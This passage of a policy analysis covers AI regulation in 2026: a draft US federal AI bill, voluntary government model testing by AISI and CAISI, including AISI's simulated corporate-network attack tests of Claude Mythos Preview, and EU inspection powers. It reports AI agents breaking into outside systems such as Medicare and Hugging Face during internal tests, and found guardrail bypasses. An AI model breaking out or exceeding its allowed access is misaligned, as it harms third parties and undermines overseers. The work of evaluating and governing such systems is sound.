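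On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal framework. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the commission rejected it within hours. The mission is unlikely to have led to the draft, although it took place less than a month before the release, because the people who went rejected the proposal.

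### The Austin trip and the draft bill

Shaw reported that the draft came out four days after a dozen congressional aides returned from Austin, Texas, where they had been guests of the ITI Institute. The group included senior counsels for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Lieu and Foushee. The trip consisted of tours, dinners and briefings with companies such as Google, Nvidia and Dell, which Shaw noted were lobbying for industry-friendly federal rules.

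The travel records suggest a slightly longer gap of seven days between the planned return and the draft. The ITI Institute's filing with the House and an aide's authorisation form from the Clerk of the House both list the trip as 26 to 28 May.

The filing lists an opening dinner on the "American Tech Stack", meaning the layers of infrastructure, data, models and applications that make up an AI product. According to the itinerary from the Clerk of the House, speakers included Zoom's chief marketing officer and an Nvidia policy director, and Google Cloud and Waymo also sent policy staff. People in such jobs can explain what their companies want from Congress, but they are less likely to know how a laboratory tests a model.

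The draft Great American AI Act would require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. For three years, it would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate models after deployment and pass general laws that happen to cover AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists further duties for frontier developers, including reporting critical safety incidents and protecting employees who blow the whistle.

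The institute's parent body, the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the draft, and its chief executive, Jason Oxman, said he looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms". In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, welcomed serious regulation of dangerous AI but opposed any limit on the states, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the limit "a generational mistake". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported some opposition from industry groups.

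### Why the draft probably came first

The draft is 269 pages long and was released four full working days after the aides' planned return. Writing it after the trip would have required about 67 pages a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the sponsors also had a joint article ready for Bloomberg Law.

Press coverage and the draft's history are better evidence than the page count. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) called the framework "long-expected" and said the limit on state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism. Obernolte had announced in January that he planned a bill to establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems. That idea came from a task force he had co-led in the previous Congress. The draft includes it, along with provisions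 on fraud, workforce surveys, education and research that had little to do with the programme in Austin.

LawAI, a legal research institute, described the draft as the product of months of intense negotiation. It reported that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. The provision ITI most wanted was therefore under discussion well before the trip to Austin.

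LawAI also reported Trahan's written statement that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill. If so, a company influenced the legislation through a public announcement that every member of Congress could read, rather than through a visit.

Other events would explain the timing at least as well as the trip does. The White House issued an executive order on AI security two days before the draft, and Illinois had just passed a safety bill for frontier models. ITI may also have timed its trip to suit the bill. House rules require aides to file their paperwork 30 days before a trip, so ITI should have settled its dates by late April, when the negotiations were probably well advanced. Nothing in the filings shows that it knew when the draft would appear.

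The draft's content is mixed evidence too. Shaw reported that ITI and its members wanted Congress to override state laws, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary. The draft would override state laws for three years, but its compulsory audits conflict with the preference for voluntary standards. The audit requirement suggests independence from industry, though perhaps only from part of it. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, later said that large AI developers and safety advocates both supported outside audits.

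The trip could still have affected wording in the final week or, more plausibly, what happened to the bill afterwards. Emmer, Lieu and Foushee weren't among the six members who released the draft, but their offices would help decide how colleagues received it. The Energy and Commerce counsels worked for the committee that would examine the safety rules. If the trip influenced them, the effect is more likely to appear in later amendments than in the June draft. The aides to Lieu and Foushee had both been to Austin, yet the commission their bosses co-chaired rejected the draft, which is slight evidence against the idea that the trip won people over.

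### The bill from June to December

In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte's office invited comments from experts, the public and other interested parties before the bill's formal introduction. As a single bill, the Act might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven bills that the House Science Committee approved in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

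The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction on 23 July and described its requirements for audits and transparency reports. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose counsels had been to Austin. Comparing it line by line with the June draft would show what changed after the trip, but seven weeks of public comment could explain any change just as well.

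Trahan's office identified two California laws that the limit on states would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. The office also said that federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

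Congressional leaders were in less of a hurry. On 29 September, Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have created an AI safety board and given it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected, partly because he thought the board would have too much power. Senator Andy Kim, who supported the bill, cited public events, as Trahan had, pointing to safety incidents that companies had disclosed in the previous few weeks.

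In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expected Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, to become its chairman in January. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The House Democratic commission's view will matter more once its party controls the House. Its rejection of the June draft suggests the limit on state laws will be harder to pass, although Trahan is also a Democrat and the party could still accept a weaker version. It's also unclear who will lead on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the likely next Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, hadn't ruled out a special AI panel and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one.

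### Making influence traceable

Many of these uncertainties come from missing records, most of which would take little effort to produce. A committee that publishes a note of a visit could cite the note whenever its report relies on something members heard there. The European Parliament's trade committee already lists hosts and follow-up actions in its mission reports, which outsiders can use to start tracing what a visit led to.

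| Record | What it could have settled |
|---|---|
| A footnote wherever a report uses something from a visit | Whether the Commons committee heard about the kill switch from DeepMind or only from the BBC |
| The names and jobs of the hosts | Which companies told Stowell's group about the California bill |
| A short statement of what the visitors learned | What Gottheimer's "clearer picture" of a federal framework was |
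| Dated versions of a draft bill | Whether any clause of the federal draft changed between 26 May and 4 June |

The statement of lessons would probably be the most useful, if visitors write it soon after they return. A statement such as "We had expected developers to choose their own auditors, and we no longer think they should" gives readers the visitors' position before and after the trip, and something to look for in the next bill. "We learned a great deal" would not help them. House aides already have to explain before a sponsored trip how it relates to their duties. The House could also ask them afterward what they learned that bears on legislation they are working on.

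Members might write such statements to flatter a host, or leave out lessons that would make them seem influenced by a company. Comparing the statements with members' earlier public positions would expose only some of these distortions.

Dated drafts would be better evidence because they are harder to alter afterwards, but legislators would resist publishing them. Negotiators must be able to offer a compromise and withdraw it, and Trahan had been criticised for the limit on state laws even before the draft came out. Releasing earlier drafts only after a bill is formally introduced would protect most of that bargaining. Readers could then see which clauses changed in the week after a visit, although they would still have to find out who asked for the changes.

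## Access for government testing institutes

On a tour, the lab decides what visitors see a model do. Staff at a government testing institute set the tasks themselves, run each one repeatedly and count the failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Department of Commerce, both work this way. Their technical access is far better than a visitor's, but neither institute has a legal right to it.

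### From agreement to report

Access begins with an agreement between the institute and the company. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency NIST, describes terms covering testing before and after public release, as well as other research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released.

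The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a written parliamentary answer in March 2026 by Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such memoranda are normally statements of intent, not binding contracts.

The company then supplies a version of the model. Developers frequently give CAISI one with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have helped, so they need a version that doesn't refuse. To test the safeguards, they need the version the public will use. A legislator who hears that an institute "tested the model" should therefore ask which version it tested.

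After the tests, the institute tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to fix. Narayan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both addressed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models. That is probably the best evidence that voluntary testing makes models safer, but he didn't say how many AISI had found, so readers can't tell whether the companies fixed most of them or only a small share.

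Publication comes last, and it doesn't always happen.

### Where the testers work and what they see

Neither institute states in its published account whether its staff work on company premises or connect from elsewhere. NIST mentions testing "in classified environments", which suggests that some of the work is done on systems cleared for government secrets rather than in a company's ordinary offices. AISI built its own simulated computer networks for its cyber tests and could run those tests without sending anyone to the laboratory. Both institutes therefore seem likely to work remotely, but this is an inference.

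The accounts are also vague about what testers see beyond the model. NIST refers to "information-sharing" without saying what is shared. Neither institute mentions incident logs, training records or minutes of release decisions, which aren't needed to test what a model can do. A tester could therefore know a model well and still know very little about how the company behaves. For example, OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records of old runs. An institute with access only to the finished model could have found that it was inclined to break into websites, but not that it had already done so.

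Specialists from across the US government can join CAISI's evaluations, an advantage that AISI may lack. They also give feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

### A simulated attack in ten attempts

Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model's hacking abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

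These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

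Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

A demonstration could easily have misled visitors in either direction. If the true success rate was 30%, visitors who watched one live attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, which might have reassured them. At the same rate, a company that made ten attempts in private would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show on video, without showing the failures. AISI published all ten results, along with competing models' scores on the same task.

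Ten attempts is still a small number, so three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The simulation was easier than many real targets. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones. The token budget, however, may have led the test to understate the model's ability, because performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and an attacker with more money might do better.

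Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair point against the more alarming predictions, but it doesn't contradict AISI's result, which concerns what a model can do when someone directs it at a poorly defended network. Whether anyone does this after a launch also depends on the safeguards and on who wants to attack.

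AISI's result was out of date within about a month. On 13 May, the day Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The improvement from three completions to six isn't convincing by itself, since two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A company that keeps training a model after handing it over could release a more capable version than the one the institute tested.

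Repeated tests also let AISI measure the pace of change, which it couldn't do from a single visit. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

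Methods for testing agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human prompting, are less mature. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, explained in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way. AISI's step counts are an improvement on a simple pass or fail, but they measure progress through an attack and would not record damage that an agent could do in an ordinary job.

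### Voluntary access in Britain

In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card summarising how it had built and tested the model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared in late June. The signatories also complained that the card lacked substantive detail on external tests and that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI was involved.

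Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

The reply came five months after the release and confirmed that AISI had tested the model, but left unclear whether it had done so before or after the public got access. The two sides also seem to have differed over what counted as a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and said in May that a detailed technical report would come with the final version. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester with the dates of the tests. The parliamentarians' definition seems better,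 because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Ministers have also declined to say which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. This policy protects companies that refuse access, because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies whose results are confidential, much as visitors in Dye's model can't distinguish a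 bad score from no score.

The March question was whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan referred the questioner to the published memoranda and didn't name any deliverables. As examples of cooperation, he said that Anthropic was developing an assistant for the government's website and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. These examples raise a further worry, since a government that depends on a company's models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nothing in the answer suggests that this has affected AISI's tests.

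The most direct challenge came in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, but that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked whether the minister would accept that voluntary cooperation was insufficient and give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models.

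The minister replied that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before they were launched. Because of the models' potential risks, particularly those of Mythos, the government had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on what they needed to do, since many basic precautions generally make such models less effective. On regulation, she said that the government continued to support sector-based regulators in dealing with AI risks in their own fields, as they were best placed to know the risks and how to mitigate them.

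She didn't explain why the release went ahead, and neither confirmed nor disputed the peer's account of AISI's findings. The measures she described would help potential victims defend themselves but wouldn't change what Anthropic released. The exchange doesn't establish that Anthropic ignored AISI, since the company may have fixed the weaknesses, or fixed the worst and judged the rest tolerable. Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was addressing a jailbreak in Fable. The minister replied that AISI tested models, gave developers feedback and published its findings, but didn't say whether the government had checked.

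There is a reasonable case for keeping the arrangement voluntary. The minister said that AISI had early access because developers respected it, and a company might well share less with a body that could stop its launch. But a voluntary arrangement leaves the final decision to the company whenever it disagrees with the testers about a risk. The EU has chosen binding powers instead.

### The American order

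Reports differ on whether US review is voluntary or required, sometimes within a single sentence. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) reported that companies "would be required to submit their frontier models on a voluntary review basis". The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is clearer. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that officials set through a classified process.

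| Question | Text of the order | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer submit a model? | No; developers "would be able to" | Whether staying out has a cost |
| Who decides which models it covers? | The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials | Where the threshold lies |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | What happens if the company changes the model during that time |
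| Can the government block a release? | The order creates no such power | When officials would use other laws to do so |
| Who receives the assessments? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Whether Congress does |

The 30 days are a maximum period of access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. The period ends when the company gives the model to other selected partners, which could be well before the full public release that NTD mentioned. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

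Several analysts doubt that companies can really refuse. The law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Mondaq's legal analysis suggests participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) goes further and argues the framework is voluntary in name only.

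Their best evidence dates from 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The letter isn't officially public, but War on the Rocks, a national security website, summarised its contents from Bloomberg's reporting. The minister told the Lords that by 16 June the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

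The letter and the order are compatible. The order says its section on frontier models can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, but it doesn't stop officials from using other laws, and peers described the letter as an export control. A company can therefore lawfully decline the review and still have good reason to fear the consequences. AISI also has reason to worry, because a licence requirement for foreign persons could presumably cut off British testers.

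The framework that implements the order might resolve some of this, but the White House hasn't published it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline but declined to disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication in September. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the framework by then, while open-source developers had largely been left out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed the next day that it was still unpublished. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear on 13 October which models the framework covered and whether it barred companies from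 sharing models with foreign governments. The order's text supports the word "voluntary", but only the small group with access to the framework can check whether it adds conditions.

### What reaches legislators

American legislators now receive less information from their government's AI testers than they did in early 2026. About a week after Trump signed the order, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, which is one of the few public descriptions of how CAISI gets access.

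CAISI still wasn't publishing reports in November, although Congress had been asking since August why they had stopped. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

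Companies can still make their case in person. Altman's June meetings in Congress were planned for the day after Trump signed the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026). Anyone he met could question him about OpenAI's models, but there were soon no new CAISI reports to check his answers against. Members may be able to get test results in a classified briefing, though they couldn't quote them in a debate or show them to an outside expert.

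British legislators are better informed. They can read AISI's account of Mythos Preview, which includes the failed attempts and the lack of defenders in the tests, and the peer who challenged the minister in June based the question on AISI's findings. But AISI doesn't publish everything, and ministers won't provide a list of the models it has tested.

A committee in either country could ask when the testers received a model, whether the company released the same version, how many serious flaws the testers reported, and how many remained at launch. These facts would be of little use to an attacker. Ministers might still refuse on commercial grounds, but for Fable 5, the number of flaws left at launch would have answered much of the peer's question.

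## Legal powers to inspect AI developers

The European Commission can fine an AI developer that ignores its questions or refuses it access to a model, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But its powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't include a right to enter the developer's offices. In July 2026 it gained the right to enter premises in the EU when supervising products built on those models. Some American states rely on outside auditors or compulsory disclosure instead.

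### From a question to a fine

The AI Act places duties on a "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only a year later. In the meantime its AI Office held technical talks with developers, much like a regulator's technical visit, about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". The office reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

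The mildest formal power is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the reply.

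The Commission could use such a request to get much of what visitors can only ask for, such as incident dates or the results of failed tests, as long as it bears on compliance. It can't get facts that the company doesn't have, which in July 2026 would have included OpenAI's Medicare breach.

If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk (one serious enough to matter across the EU), particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the Board, a body of national representatives.

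The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets officials request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and to have every level of access that the company's employees have. The regulation prohibits technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. AISI and CAISI can negotiate for similar access, but developers can refuse.

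The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But without those logs, the developer would be less able to notice an outsider misusing the Commission's access, so the Commission's own security would have to be very good.

Outside experts can run an evaluation on the Commission's behalf. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff, and contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. That seems sensible when so few people can evaluate a frontier model, but it could allow the Commission to choose someone who isn't independent enough. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one.

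Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds a prima facie infringement, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

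Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists refusing access to a model, giving misleading information and breaking the Act's substantive rules as grounds for a fine. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

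The process could take years. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time in court.

The procedure gives legislators no special role. Business secrets normally stay confidential, and Article 101 requires the Commission to report fines to the Board "as appropriate" but does not mention the European Parliament. An MEP who wants to know what a developer told the AI Office would have to ask the Commission, much as British parliamentarians have to ask a minister about AISI.

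### The right to enter premises

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation contains a right to enter a model developer's premises. The closest provision is for access to the hosting infrastructure, which appears to mean a technical connection rather than a physical visit to the data centre.

EU legislators had recently written a power of entry for social media, so they could have written one for AI developers. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms and search engines. Officials can enter buildings, land and vehicles. The procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, also refer to a power to question any representative or member of staff.

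The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, added similar powers for AI systems. In the Act, a system is what people use, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the technology underlying it, such as GPT. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer also made the model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

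*Article 75a* of the Act, published online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, sets out what officials may do in an inspection. They may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can also seal rooms and files so that nobody removes anything overnight. The article relies on a 2019 EU product safety law that provides for unannounced inspections. Officials must explain the purpose of an inspection, but the article sets no notice period. Officials can inspect before opening a formal investigation.

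If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection the Office has ordered, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

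| | General-purpose models | Systems the AI Office supervises | Very large online platforms and search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | AI Act, Articles 75a–75d | Digital Services Act, Article 69 |
| Can officials enter premises? | No such power | Yes, inside the EU | Yes |
| Can they question staff there? | No such power | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the technology | Up to everything employees can reach, including weights | Access to the system and explanations of it | Explanations of algorithms and IT systems |
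| Must the Commission publish decisions? | These articles don't require it | Yes, for breaches, penalties and binding commitments | Yes, under a separate article |

The Commission has no right to enter premises in the cases where it has the deepest technical access. If it suspected that ChatGPT broke a rule for AI systems, it could send inspectors to OpenAI's office in Dublin. They couldn't compel entry to the San Francisco headquarters, where the people who decide when to release a model are more likely to work. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so inspectors have fewer rules to enforce for now.

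It's less clear whether inspectors could use what they found in Dublin in a case about the underlying model. The wording of Article 75a seems to permit it, because it limits the use of the information they gather to the purposes of the AI Act, which covers both systems and models. A developer would probably object that the Commission was using one power to make up for the lack of another.

### The first requests

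The European Commission began using its powers over AI models in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in the AI Office's informal talks.

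The Commission didn't at first name the recipients of its requests, but by 12 October press reports, including Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), had identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the access an Anthropic model gained to three outside organisations. Virkkunen argued, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

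Bot Mutiny noted that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents broke out during internal tests, while the Act is mainly about models on the market. Virkkunen maintained that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the Commission loses this argument, its powers won't cover some of the conduct that most worries legislators. Models already on the market when the duties began also have a transition period.

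On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies. Arab48 reported that more than 30 companies had replied about safety and security, whereas Mondaq linked that number to copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate on this point. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission may have contacted some companies only because their paperwork was missing.

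The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German news site Heise. Without them, the right to demand model weights would be hard to use safely.

### Audits and disclosure in American states

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services is to oversee the developers and publish annual reports, which legislators can read without having to request information from the companies.

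California has also considered rules for auditors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct. The original version of SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but certifiers could have had a reason to be lenient if developers could choose between them.

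How much legislators learn from an audit law depends largely on who receives the full report. If only the developer receives it, a committee has to rely on the developer's summary. If a state agency also receives it, the committee can call its officials as witnesses and ask whether the summary was fair.

### Other regulators at the door

Data protection and competition regulators don't need an AI law to investigate an AI company. In the Royal Free case, for example, the ICO's 2017 finding led the hospital trust to commission the law firm Linklaters to audit its use of DeepMind's kidney app. Linklaters concluded in 2018 that this use was lawful. The audit did not include an inspection of DeepMind's laboratory.

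Two searches in France also relied on laws that aren't specific to AI. In September 2023 the country's competition authority inspected, without notice, a company in the graphics card business, which the press identified as Nvidia. In February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X, a social network in the same corporate group as the AI developer xAI, in an investigation that also covered xAI's chatbot Grok. Both searches show that authorities can enter a technology company's offices without an invitation when they suspect an offence, although neither was a safety inspection of a laboratory and prosecutors aren't regulators.

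### Do inspections work?

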